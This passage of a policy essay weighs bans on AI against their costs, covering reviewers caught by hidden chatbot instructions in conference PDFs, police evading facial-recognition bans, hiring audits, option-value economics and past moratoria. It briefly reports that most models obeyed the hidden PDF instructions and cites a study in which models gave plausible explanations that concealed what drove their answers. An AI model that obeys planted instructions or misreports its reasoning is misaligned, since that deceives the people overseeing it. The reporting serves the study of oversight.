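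The true rate was probably higher still. The organisers' figure is a reliable minimum, but they cannot set an upper limit, because the trap could catch only people who gave a chatbot the PDF and copied its answer into the review. A reviewer who asked a chatbot for its opinion of a paper and then wrote the review in their own words would not have been detected. Some who did copy the answer may also have been missed, because most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always, in tests before the deadline, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

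Even the minimum is striking, because these reviewers had agreed to the rule and did not strongly prefer the alternative. But the organisers caught hundreds of them with little effort because they controlled the documents. An employer could hide similar instructions in its own files, although employees would presumably learn to look for them.

Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, instead required authors and reviewers in 2026 to disclose any use of a language model, and made them responsible for what the model produced. Under that rule, a reviewer who uses AI and is willing to say so leaves a record, while a ban would give the same reviewer a reason to hide it. Disclosure still needs enforcement, and ICLR planned to punish people who broke its policy. The case for a ban is stronger where using AI is itself harmful, for instance when authors don't want anyone to give their unpublished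 papers to a chatbot.

### Police who asked a neighbouring force

People can also pass forbidden work to someone the ban doesn't cover. By 2024, Vermont and 21 American cities and counties had voted to stop their police from using facial recognition, which compares a photograph of a suspect with a large database of faces. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that officers in Austin and San Francisco, two of the largest cities with a ban, had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

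The Austin council's 2020 resolution also prohibited city employees from using information that someone else had obtained through facial recognition, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. But Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, a company with a database of billions of images from social media and other websites. Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives passed his name around as someone who could help.

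San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches after the city banned the technology in 2019, and none produced a match. The department said the requests had broken the city's law and that it had not authorised them. The city did not penalise the department. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, described another way round the ban that would be much harder to detect. He said the police sent fliers with pictures of suspects to other agencies, which might run the searches without being asked. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

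The searches left different records in the two cities. San Francisco police must list their use of surveillance technology in an annual report to the board of supervisors, and the five requests appeared there. In Austin, MacMillan relied on public records requests and confidential sources, who supplied emails between the two forces. An email can show that an officer asked for a search and received photographs, but a proper search log would also show which image the officer submitted, which other faces the software suggested and who chose among them.

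The bans only partly explain the poor records. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention facial recognition in police reports even where it is legal, and that prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. If Austin had allowed the searches, defence lawyers might have learned no more about them. San Francisco's reporting rule did more for transparency than allowing the searches would have, and the city could combine it with a ban.

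Thirteen known searches in more than three years is also a small number for a large city. A force with its own subscription would probably have run many more, so the ban may well have reduced the total. In the L·k test, L looks low, although nobody knows how many requests went undiscovered. The searches that still took place may have been riskier than legal ones. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with people untrained in the software could lead to more mistakes. At least seven innocent Americans have said in lawsuits that police wrongly arrested them after using facial recognition.

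### Screening 1,000 job applicants

People who obey a ban on AI have to do the task themselves or leave it undone. If they do it themselves, their decisions may be harder for an auditor to examine than a model's.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) makes the best-known argument for this view. It begins with the problem of proving discrimination in court. People who discriminate may lie about it or may not know they are doing it. An algorithm has no private motives to conceal, and an auditor with access to it can rerun it.

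Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on a distinction between two algorithms. The one they call the trainer analyses data about past employees and produces the screener, which scores each new applicant. People make the important choices when they set up the trainer, deciding which past employees to include, which outcome to predict (such as sales or attendance) and what information to make available. If they then run the training properly, the screener follows more or less mechanically. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that an auditor can trace any difference between groups to one of those choices, to the way the company ran the training, or to differences that existed before the company made any decision.

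In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 applications for sales jobs, half from men and half from women, and invites 70 men and 30 women to an interview. If a model chose them and the company kept the model and all its records, an auditor could start by changing every applicant's recorded sex and running the model again. If the model never sees that field, its choices won't change. It could still be using something else that differs between men and women, so the auditor would then look at how the company built it.

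The company trained the model to predict hours worked. When the auditor retrains it to predict sales revenue, the number of women it selects rises from 30 to 40, and removing employment gaps from the data raises it to 46. The original model left women 20 invitations short of an even split. The choice of outcome accounts for ten of these and the employment gaps for six, though making the changes in another order might give a slightly different division. The last four could come from real differences between the applicants or from flaws in the past data. The auditor can then ask the managers why they chose to predict hours for a sales job.

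Now suppose a recruiter did the screening by hand. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each résumé, and 80% of that time on six items, including the applicant's name. At that speed, one person could screen all 1,000 applications in 100 minutes. The auditor could see from the invitations that the recruiter chose 70 men and 30 women. But if the recruiter says he was looking for "good workers", the auditor has no way to find out what he would have done if a particular woman had been a man.

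The auditor could look for men and women with the same qualifications and compare their results. This works badly when many qualifications matter and the company has few recent hires. The auditor could also send the company fictitious applications. In one experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls. That was strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it could not prove that any particular employer had rejected any particular person because of race. American courts have sometimes insisted on that kind of proof. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a black man's death sentence despite statistics showing racial disparities in capital punishment, because the statistics did not prove discrimination in his own case.

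The table adds a third possibility, in which the company has banned AI and the recruiter secretly uses a chatbot.

| What an auditor wants to know | Model with stored data and logs | Recruiter working by hand | Recruiter secretly using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was invited and who was rejected | Yes | Yes, if the company keeps the list | Yes, if the company keeps the list |
| What information affected the decision | The exact inputs and their effects | The résumé, but not which parts mattered | Perhaps, if the chat history survives |
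| What the screening was meant to achieve | The outcome the model predicts | Whatever the recruiter remembers | The recruiter's instructions, if they survive |
| Whether a different sex or name would have changed the result | Yes, by running the model again | No, only statistical evidence | Roughly, if the same chatbot is still available |
| Whether a person overrode the first result | Yes | Only if the recruiter made notes | Probably not |
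| Whether AI was involved at all | Yes | Yes, if the recruiter is honest | Not unless someone finds out |

In the last column, the auditor would probably question the recruiter about reasoning a chatbot had done. That is worse than no explanation, because it could lead the auditor to the wrong cause.

An auditor can learn more about human decisions by spending more. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) mentions affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, but describes them as almost certainly more expensive than examining a model. The cost might be justified for a single important decision, such as a senior appointment, but would be much harder to justify for 1,000 applications that a recruiter sorted in an afternoon.

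### Good paper records and bad computer logs

The comparison above is unfair to manual work because it sets a well-documented model against a recruiter who takes no notes. Many people who work by hand keep thorough records. Accountants match payments to invoices and to the people who approved them. Nurses write down which drug they gave, how much and when. Courts keep transcripts, and judges often publish reasons that a higher court can review.

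These records are good evidence of what someone did, but weaker evidence of why. An auditor can trace missing money through a handwritten ledger without knowing what the bookkeeper was thinking. A judge's written reasons let an appeal court decide whether a sentence was lawful, but they may not reveal whether the defendant's race affected it. A researcher looking for racial bias in judges' decisions is therefore not much better off than one looking for it in recruiters' decisions.

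Good manual records also take time to establish. Hospitals and courts keep them because laws and professional rules have required it for decades. A company that suddenly has to stop using AI to screen applicants won't have such a system ready. It could introduce one, for example by having recruiters score every applicant on the same five criteria before they see a name. But screening would take far longer than six seconds per applicant, and the company might be tempted to skip the scoring.

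AI systems often fall short of the standard in the table. Kleinberg and colleagues made their case conditional on laws requiring companies to store training data and other components. Without those laws, they warned, discrimination could become even harder to detect. They also noted that some systems, such as those that choose online advertisements, are retrained so often that their operators may keep no copy of the version that made a given decision.

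Their argument also predates modern chatbots, and only part of it applies to them. A company that screens applicants with a general-purpose language model normally has no access to the developer's training data or methods, so an auditor can't retrain the model to see which choices mattered. The auditor can still change the name on a résumé and submit it again, as long as the provider still offers that version of the model. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the auditor would have to repeat each test many times and compare the averages.

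A model's explanation of its own decision may not reveal what influenced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues emphasise that people, similarly, invent reasons for a choice after making it. So a log of a model's explanations might be no more useful than an interview with the recruiter. The model's advantage over the recruiter is that an auditor can test it again under different conditions.

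Even that advantage is limited to tasks with fixed inputs, such as a pile of résumés. If an AI agent spends a week negotiating with a supplier, an auditor can't make the supplier repeat the negotiation, and would have to rely on the agent's log, much as they would rely on a human negotiator's emails.

### When going back to manual work weakens oversight

Whether a ban makes work harder to check depends on the records people keep under it and the records they would have kept without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company allows AI and its staff make 600 of every 1,000 decisions with the company's AI tool, 100 with chatbots on their own phones and 300 by hand. After a ban, they make 150 with their own chatbots and 850 by hand. Nobody can audit the decisions that involve private chatbots.

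| | Staff keep good records of manual decisions | Staff keep poor records of manual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The company's AI tool keeps full logs | 900 auditable decisions fall to 850 | 600 auditable decisions fall to none |
| The company's AI tool keeps no useful logs | 300 auditable decisions rise to 850 | None before or after the ban |

The ban seriously damages oversight in only one of the four cases, where undocumented human judgement replaces a well-logged tool. Hiring is often like this, at least if the company has met the conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues set. Accounting is closer to the top left, where the ban otherwise makes little difference and the only loss of oversight comes from secret use. In the bottom left, the ban improves oversight considerably. An employer whose staff have been pasting customers' details into an unlogged chatbot could be in that position, if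 most of them obey the ban.

Critics are right that a return to manual work would leave fewer records of some tasks, but they often compare the ban with an AI system that keeps better logs than most employers now have. An employer gets better oversight from AI only if it requires those logs, keeps the version of the model that made each decision, and lets someone independent examine both. An employer that won't do this loses little oversight by banning the tool.

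The proposals to ban advanced AI would affect everyday work to very different degrees. A company could probably keep a well-logged hiring tool under MIRI's draft treaty or a moratorium on new data centres, though the moratorium might make it more expensive to run. If Schlangen is right about how much S. 5493 covers, many employers would lose tools they already use under that bill. Some of their employees would probably run downloaded models on their own computers instead, and neither the employer nor the model's developer would have a log.

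## What makes a policy irreversible, and what does that cost?

Even if a ban pushed no work out of sight, it could turn out to be a mistake, and governments might struggle to undo it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions that are hard to undo, mostly in connection with forests, pollution and climate change. Both critics and supporters of a ban can draw on this research, because its reasoning applies to building a dangerous technology as well as to prohibiting one.

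### What "irreversible" means

Repealing a ban on frontier AI might not restore what the ban took away. If Congress lifted one after 20 years, companies would have to train new researchers, obtain chips even if the factories that made them had closed, and persuade investors that the ban would not return. The ban would be less reversible the more this rebuilding cost, the longer it took and the less likely it was to happen.

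Reversibility is a matter of degree. An online forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that someone has to work to reverse. If a ban on advanced AI were repealed, researchers' fear of prosecution would probably fade soon afterward, but somebody would have to rebuild the industry.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) pointed out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. So calling a ban irreversible means little unless we explain what nobody could restore.

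People often call a harm irreversible when they mean only that it is serious and lasting. Sunstein pointed out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, yet nobody takes special precautions against it. In this sense, the deaths Kurzweil feared among patients during a halt would be a very large harm of the ban, to be weighed against any deaths it might prevent. Calling them irreversible adds nothing to the comparison, since the deaths prevented would have been just as permanent.

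Economists define irreversibility more narrowly. A choice is irreversible to the extent that it uses up money or opportunities that nobody can recover. Whoever makes it also loses flexibility, because better information may arrive too late to act on. Sunstein compared this to marriage in a society where divorce is difficult, so people should do a great deal to keep their options open before the wedding. The objection to a ban is strongest in this sense, because it doesn't depend on the ban being a bad idea today.

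People can also call a loss irreversible when nothing could replace what is lost, as when a species dies out. Sunstein took this seriously, but he added that unique things are not infinitely valuable and that people make trade-offs involving them all the time. Human extinction would be a loss of this kind, and so, perhaps, would the loss of freedom under the permanent global tyranny that some critics fear a worldwide ban could bring. Sunstein's general warning that "we are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility" applies to both.

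### Why waiting can be worth more than it seems

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed how much difference irreversibility should make to a decision. Their example was a virgin redwood forest. If its owners preserve it this year, they can still log it next year, but if they log it now, they can't undo it. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

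Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in two periods. An authority chooses now whether to develop a piece of land, without knowing what the land will be worth later in either condition. By the second period it will know. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land, θ for what the authority doesn't yet know, and E for an average over the possibilities. Then:

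value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

An authority that waits learns θ before picking the better use, so its expected second-period benefit is the average of the best outcomes. A conventional cost-benefit analysis treats both decisions as made today, so it values the second period at max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}, the better of the two averages. The average of the best outcomes is never lower than the best of the averages, and the difference is the option value. Leaving it out undervalues waiting. An irreversible choice therefore needs a larger expected benefit to justify it than a simple comparison of averages would suggest, even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

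Fisher thought it more accurate to call option value a conditional value of information, meaning what information is worth to someone who can still act on it. It exists only when the future is uncertain, people learn more as time passes, and at least one of the choices is hard to undo. The result holds most clearly for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to trade consumption today for consumption later.

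Supporters of a ban can compare the forest to a world without superintelligence, which humanity can give up later but perhaps never get back. Critics can reply that a worldwide ban is also hard to undo, so it should need stronger justification too.

### Precautions that are hard to undo

Climate economists had the same argument in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. But companies can't recover the money they spend on cleaner power stations, which is a reason to wait. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, described these as sunk benefits and sunk costs of acting early, and used a numerical example to show their opposite effects on when to act.

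In Pindyck's example, a policy costing $2 billion, none of it recoverable, would end emissions of a pollutant and prevent an expected $2.5 billion of damage. A conventional analysis would favour adopting it at once. But in ten years people will learn whether each ton in the environment does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and if it is $10, the policy will not have been worth its cost.

| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
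|---|---|---|
| Policy cost is entirely sunk | Wait ten years | $87 million |
| Pollutant disappears half as fast | Act now | $162 million |
| Governments can recover 90% of the cost if they drop the policy | Act now | $98 million |
| Damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 a ton, with the cost entirely sunk | Wait ten years | $506 million |

The third case is the most relevant to AI. When governments could recover most of the cost of a mistake, they had less reason to wait for better evidence. The break-even point was about 75% recovery. Showing that a ban would be hard to reverse therefore gives its supporters a reason to make it easier to reverse. If they can, the case for adopting it early becomes stronger.

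In the fourth case, a worse possible outcome made waiting more attractive. Pindyck had kept the average damage the same, so the good outcome also became better. If the damage is severe, people will adopt the policy in ten years anyway. They would regret acting early only if the damage turned out to be slight, so only the good outcome affects the value of waiting. This result doesn't apply directly to arguments about extinction, since someone who describes a worse AI catastrophe is usually raising the average damage too.

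Other models have led to different conclusions. Saphores, an economist, and Carr, who worked at Morgan Stanley, found no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment was small, but when that uncertainty was large, they concluded that society should cut emissions immediately. Charles Kolstad suggested in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could encourage flexibility. By analogy, a moratorium on AI might be better than a ban, provided people believe it will end.

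Politics can also make a decision harder to undo. Sunstein quoted a 1989 opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeal court judge, wrote of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". Breyer was explaining why courts should sometimes stop a government project until officials have studied its environmental effects. The same instinct could make people reluctant to scrap a half-built data centre or an international inspectorate with thousands of staff.

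### A two-period illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how much can be lost when a policy is hard to reverse. Suppose that advanced AI would be catastrophic with probability p = 0.1, causing a loss of D = 500, and would otherwise bring a benefit of B = 100. A government can let developers proceed, ban the technology permanently, or pause until it knows whether AI would be catastrophic. The government always learns the answer during the pause, but the delay reduces the benefit by 10%, to 90. It keeps the pause in place if AI would be catastrophic and otherwise lifts it with probability q, which may be less than 1 because politicians disagree or officials like their new powers.

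proceeding now = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

permanent ban = 0

pause = 0.9 × q × 90 = 81q

The pause is better than proceeding if q, the chance that the government lifts it after good news, is greater than about 0.49. If the government is certain to lift it, the pause is worth 81, twice as much as proceeding. If q is only one in four, the pause is worth about 20, half as much as proceeding. The value lost to irreversibility is 81 × (1 − q), which is the whole 81 for a permanent ban because q is zero.

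The example also illustrates Arrow and Fisher's option value. If the government paused, learned nothing and then let developers proceed anyway, the expected value would be 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31. If it learned the answer during the pause, the expected value would be 81. The difference of 50 is the option value, which equals the expected loss the government avoids by learning the answer.

A pause in which nobody learns anything is therefore worth 31, compared with 40 for proceeding, which is why the critics' doubts about learning from weaker models matter. If the pause had only a 50% chance of revealing the answer, and the government kept it in place until it had that answer, the pause would be worth 40.5 even with q = 1, barely more than proceeding.

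A larger catastrophe lowers the bar for a pause.

| Loss if AI is catastrophic (D) | Value of proceeding | Value of a permanent ban | A pause beats proceeding if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 40 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 700 | 20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 0 | Better at any q |

With D = 1,000, even a permanent ban would be better than proceeding. It would still lose the 81 that a reliable pause could have secured, which is a reason to design a better pause rather than to proceed. Irreversibility therefore counts against a ban only to the extent that q, the chance of lifting it, is low and the possible loss is not too large. The best available evidence about q is how governments have treated earlier bans.

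Reversibility depends on the cost and speed of restarting the industry, as well as on q, the probability that the government lifts the pause. If restarting cost 20, the pause would be worth 63q, and q would have to exceed 0.63 for the pause to be better than proceeding. If restarting took so long that the benefit fell to 60, q would have to exceed 0.74. If the benefit fell below about 44, the pause would be worse than proceeding even if the government was certain to lift it.

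Making a pause easier to lift isn't always an improvement, because a government might also lift it after bad news. Sunstein noted that people sometimes choose to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, and he called the benefit precommitment value. Suppose a strict pause has a 60% chance of being lifted after good news and no chance after bad news, while a looser one has an 80% chance after good news and a 20% chance after bad news. With D = 500, the looser pause is worth more, at about 55 compared with 49 for the strict one. With D = 1,000, the looser pause is worth only 45, while the strict one is still worth about 49.

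### When nobody can agree on the probability

The illustration gives p a single value, but people who study AI disagree about the real value by far more than a factor of ten. Proceeding is worth 100 − 600p in the example, so it is worth 94 to someone who believes p is 0.01 and −80 to someone who believes p is 0.3. Economists often call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a later article by Sunstein, suggested that it might apply to AI. Deep uncertainty is a slightly wider term that also covers disagreement about which model to use.

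One response is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued for this approach to regulating AI. In the example, the worst outcome of proceeding is −500, while the worst outcome of a ban or a pause is 0, so the government should not proceed. Sunstein found maximin tempting but saw serious problems with it. The main problem here is that it ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so a very unlikely outcome can decide the choice if it is bad enough. If critics added a remote chance that any ban or pause would lead to a global tyranny worth −600, the government should proceed under the same rule.

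**Minimax regret** is less one-sided. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the result the best choice would have given. The government picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The table uses q = 0.5.

| Choice | Regret if AI is catastrophic | Regret if AI is beneficial | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pause | 0 | 55 | 55 |

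Under this rule, the government would pause for any q above zero, because even a small chance of lifting the pause gives it a lower largest regret than a permanent ban.

However, this version still ignores p, so it would lead to the same decision even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. A government could instead calculate its regret over the range of probabilities that experts consider plausible. If experts put p between 0.01 and 0.1, the largest regret from proceeding is only 0.5, against about 49 for the pause, so the government should proceed. If the range extends to 0.2, the largest regret from proceeding rises to 56, and the government should pause. The dispute then shifts from p to whose estimates to include, which may be a little easier to settle, but that choice is hardly neutral.

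In **robust decision-making**, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, analysts start by testing each policy against many possible futures instead of ranking the options. They look for the conditions in which it does badly, then try to redesign it. Suppose the government would accept any policy that came within 50 points of the best available one. A pause with q above about 0.56 would pass at every value of p. With such a pause available, proceeding would fail once p exceeded about 0.18, and a permanent ban would fail if p were low. A pause can fail when both q and p are low. With q at 0.25 and p at 0.01, it would fall 72 points short of the best available policy.

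The government would therefore adopt a pause and focus on raising q, which it can influence more easily than p. But the 50-point limit on an acceptable shortfall is a judgement. If the limit were 10 points, the only option that passed everywhere would be a pause that the government was certain to lift.

**Adaptive plans** set out in advance what evidence would change the policy. Under Britain's plan for protecting London from floods, officials monitor the sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone major works as those indicators change. For AI, the government could start with a pause and commit to lifting it once a model had passed certain tests. If this commitment raised q from 0.3 to 0.8, the pause in the example would rise in value from 24 to 65.

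A government could also let developers proceed and commit to stopping them at the first sign of danger. If it could always stop them in time, proceeding would be worth 90, more than even a perfectly reliable pause. For proceeding to remain better than that pause, the chance of stopping in time would have to exceed 82%. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives reasons to doubt that a government could count on stopping them in time. As chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models, governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, and Barnett warns that they might not know when they had passed the point of no return. He recommends acting early to keep that ability, and considers the downsides of doing so today fairly small.

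### Speed limits and safety guarantees

A government can slow a technology without halting it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap on how far developers may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. In the model, people learn partly by scaling up the technology, which is risky because they can't scale it back down, and partly by waiting, which delays the benefits. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm to others, or gains too much from success.

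They proved that the right adjustable cap gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however skewed its incentives are within those limits. A company that goes more slowly than the cap is probably reacting to something it has learned, and that caution benefits everyone. With a finite number of technology levels, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later, whatever had happened in the meantime. This should appeal to anyone worried about q, because the regulator has less reason to break its promise. But their regulator acts in society's interest and starts with an agreed probability, p, that the technology is harmful, so the guarantee doesn't protect against disagreement about p.

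In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considered a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. To prevent a rival from overtaking, the regulator also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan required both promises to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

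He based his scenario on estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the company's compute. Development would again take 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumed.

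Gan prefers to devote all compute to safety research first, then develop the models on the original schedule, delayed by several months. Because compute keeps growing, a smaller share of it is enough to keep to that schedule, and the rest can continue to go to safety. One version of this plan, which puts all the spare compute into safety, requires productivity at most 21% above the minimum. At the lowest productivity at which this version works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with the 75% he again assumes at full speed, and customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

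If safety research proved less productive than the minimum, the regulator would have to break one of its promises. It could extend the pause and risk losing the lead, or let development continue above the ceiling. A regulator with an adaptive plan would need to make that choice in advance, because otherwise it would have to choose under pressure from a rival, with the pause already in force.

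## How often have bans and moratoria been lifted?

In the two-period example, a pause was better than proceeding only if the government had at least a roughly even chance of lifting it after good news. Nobody can know that chance for AI in advance, but governments and scientists have halted other technologies, and some of those halts have ended.

In 2023 a critic of an AI pause divided past moratoria into two kinds. Some ended soon, such as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) partial halt to genetic screening in 2013, and the 2014 pause in American funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Others became indefinite, such as the halt to above-ground nuclear tests that began in 1958, and national bans on cloning people or editing the human germline (making genetic changes that children inherit). The critic estimated a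 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. This could happen, for example, if a temporary pause became indefinite, as Germany's three-month nuclear power moratorium did in 2011.

The historical cases fit this division only loosely.

| Halt | Start | Stated purpose | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, by voluntary agreement | July 1974 | Time to assess the risks | February 1975 for most of them | A conference agreed on containment rules |
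| All nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union, without a treaty | Late 1958 | Help talks on a test ban | September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Nuclear tests everywhere except underground, by treaty | October 1963 | Stop radioactive fallout and slow the arms race | Still in force | |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | April 1973 | Prevent sonic booms | Repeal ordered in June 2025 | A presidential order, after quieter test flights |
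| New genetically modified crops in the EU, without a formal law | 1998–99 | Wait for rules on labelling and tracing | May 2004 | New rules, and a trade complaint |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011 | Safety review after the Fukushima accident | None; it became a permanent closure | |
| Health reports from the genetic-testing company 23andMe | November 2013 | Proof that the tests worked | 2015–17, in stages | The FDA approved tests one by one |
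| US funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | October 2014 | Time to weigh risks and benefits | December 2017 | New rules for reviewing projects |
| FDA reviews of trials using edited human embryos | December 2015 | Prevent such trials | Still in force by yearly renewal | |

The critic's nuclear example combines two separate halts. The first began in 1958, included underground tests, and rested only on announcements by three governments. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The second halt, under the 1963 treaty, has lasted partly because the treaty left underground testing legal.

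The cases of quick lifting also need some correction. The pause in virus funding lasted more than three years, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. Flu researchers' earlier pause, announced in January 2012, was supposed to last 60 days but lasted about a year. The FDA's 2013 action was a warning letter to a single company, so it is weak evidence of how a whole field restarts.

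Many countries prohibit germline editing, but there is no worldwide moratorium, and Congress has never passed a permanent American ban. Instead, since 2015 it has put a clause in the annual spending law that stops the FDA from considering applications for trials. The clause expires every year, and Congress keeps renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back within two weeks. An end date makes little difference if renewal is routine and nobody influential wants the halt to end.

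The European case shows that lifting a halt may not restore the activity. In 2004 the European Commission approved a genetically modified sweetcorn for import, which ended the moratorium in law. But European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a maize the EU approved in 1998. More than half of the member states later used a new right to ban cultivation on their own territory.

### Gene splicing and German reactors

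Recombinant DNA research combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own because another biologist feared that the bacteria in it might escape.

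The signatories had no power to enforce the pause, but researchers seem to have observed it. The signatories also said that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and that scientists should hold an international meeting early the following year.

About 140 people attended that meeting, at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with a scale that required stronger containment for riskier experiments, but continued to defer the most dangerous work. Containment could be biological as well as physical. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976, the NIH turned the scale into binding conditions for its grants.

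Two weeks later the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of local residents, who heard scientists on both sides for several months and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject and passed none. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that mice did not become infected when given weakened bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a mouse virus. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most experiments from its guidelines.

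Germany's nuclear moratorium began on 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a law that had extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. The law was less than six months old. The next day, she and the state premiers agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth was already out of service.

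Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that the plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though some older ones could not withstand the crash of even a small aircraft. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. When the three-month moratorium ended in June, no operator restarted a reactor, although the new law had not yet passed. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

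Germany carried out that decision despite later setbacks. German courts ruled that the shutdown of one plant during the moratorium had been unlawful, partly because officials had not consulted its owner. The government paid four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running for only three and a half months longer than planned. When they closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said ending nuclear power was a mistake. The companies have since said they have no interest in restarting the plants.

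The biologists ended their pause when they finished the task they had set. Merkel's pause had an end date, but she hadn't committed to restarting the reactors if the review went well, so the fairly reassuring review had little effect. She told parliament in June that Fukushima had changed her view of how much remaining risk a country should accept, a question that an inspection couldn't settle.

It also mattered who wanted each halt to end. The scientists who had stopped the DNA experiments also wanted to do them, and they could show with mice and weakened bacteria that their fears had been exaggerated. The German power companies wanted to restart their reactors too, at least at first, but politicians made the decision. Two weeks into the moratorium, Merkel's party lost a state it had governed since 1953, and the Greens took over its government.

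Germany's case shows that a temporary halt does not always end on its set date, though it is less clear-cut than critics suggest. A 2002 law had already committed the country to phasing out nuclear power, so the moratorium restored an older policy that had been popular for years. An AI moratorium could resemble either Germany's or the biologists'. AI companies would want to resume work, as the biologists did, but under most proposals someone else would decide whether they could.

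### Technologies that nobody had to ban

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposes an indefinite limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a neural network. He writes "Not now, perhaps not ever" about AI that surpasses people across the board. To support the idea, he lists technologies that humanity chose either not to develop or to stop advancing, including human cloning, germline engineering and advanced biological weapons. Biological weapons are a poor example, because the Soviet Union ran a large programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

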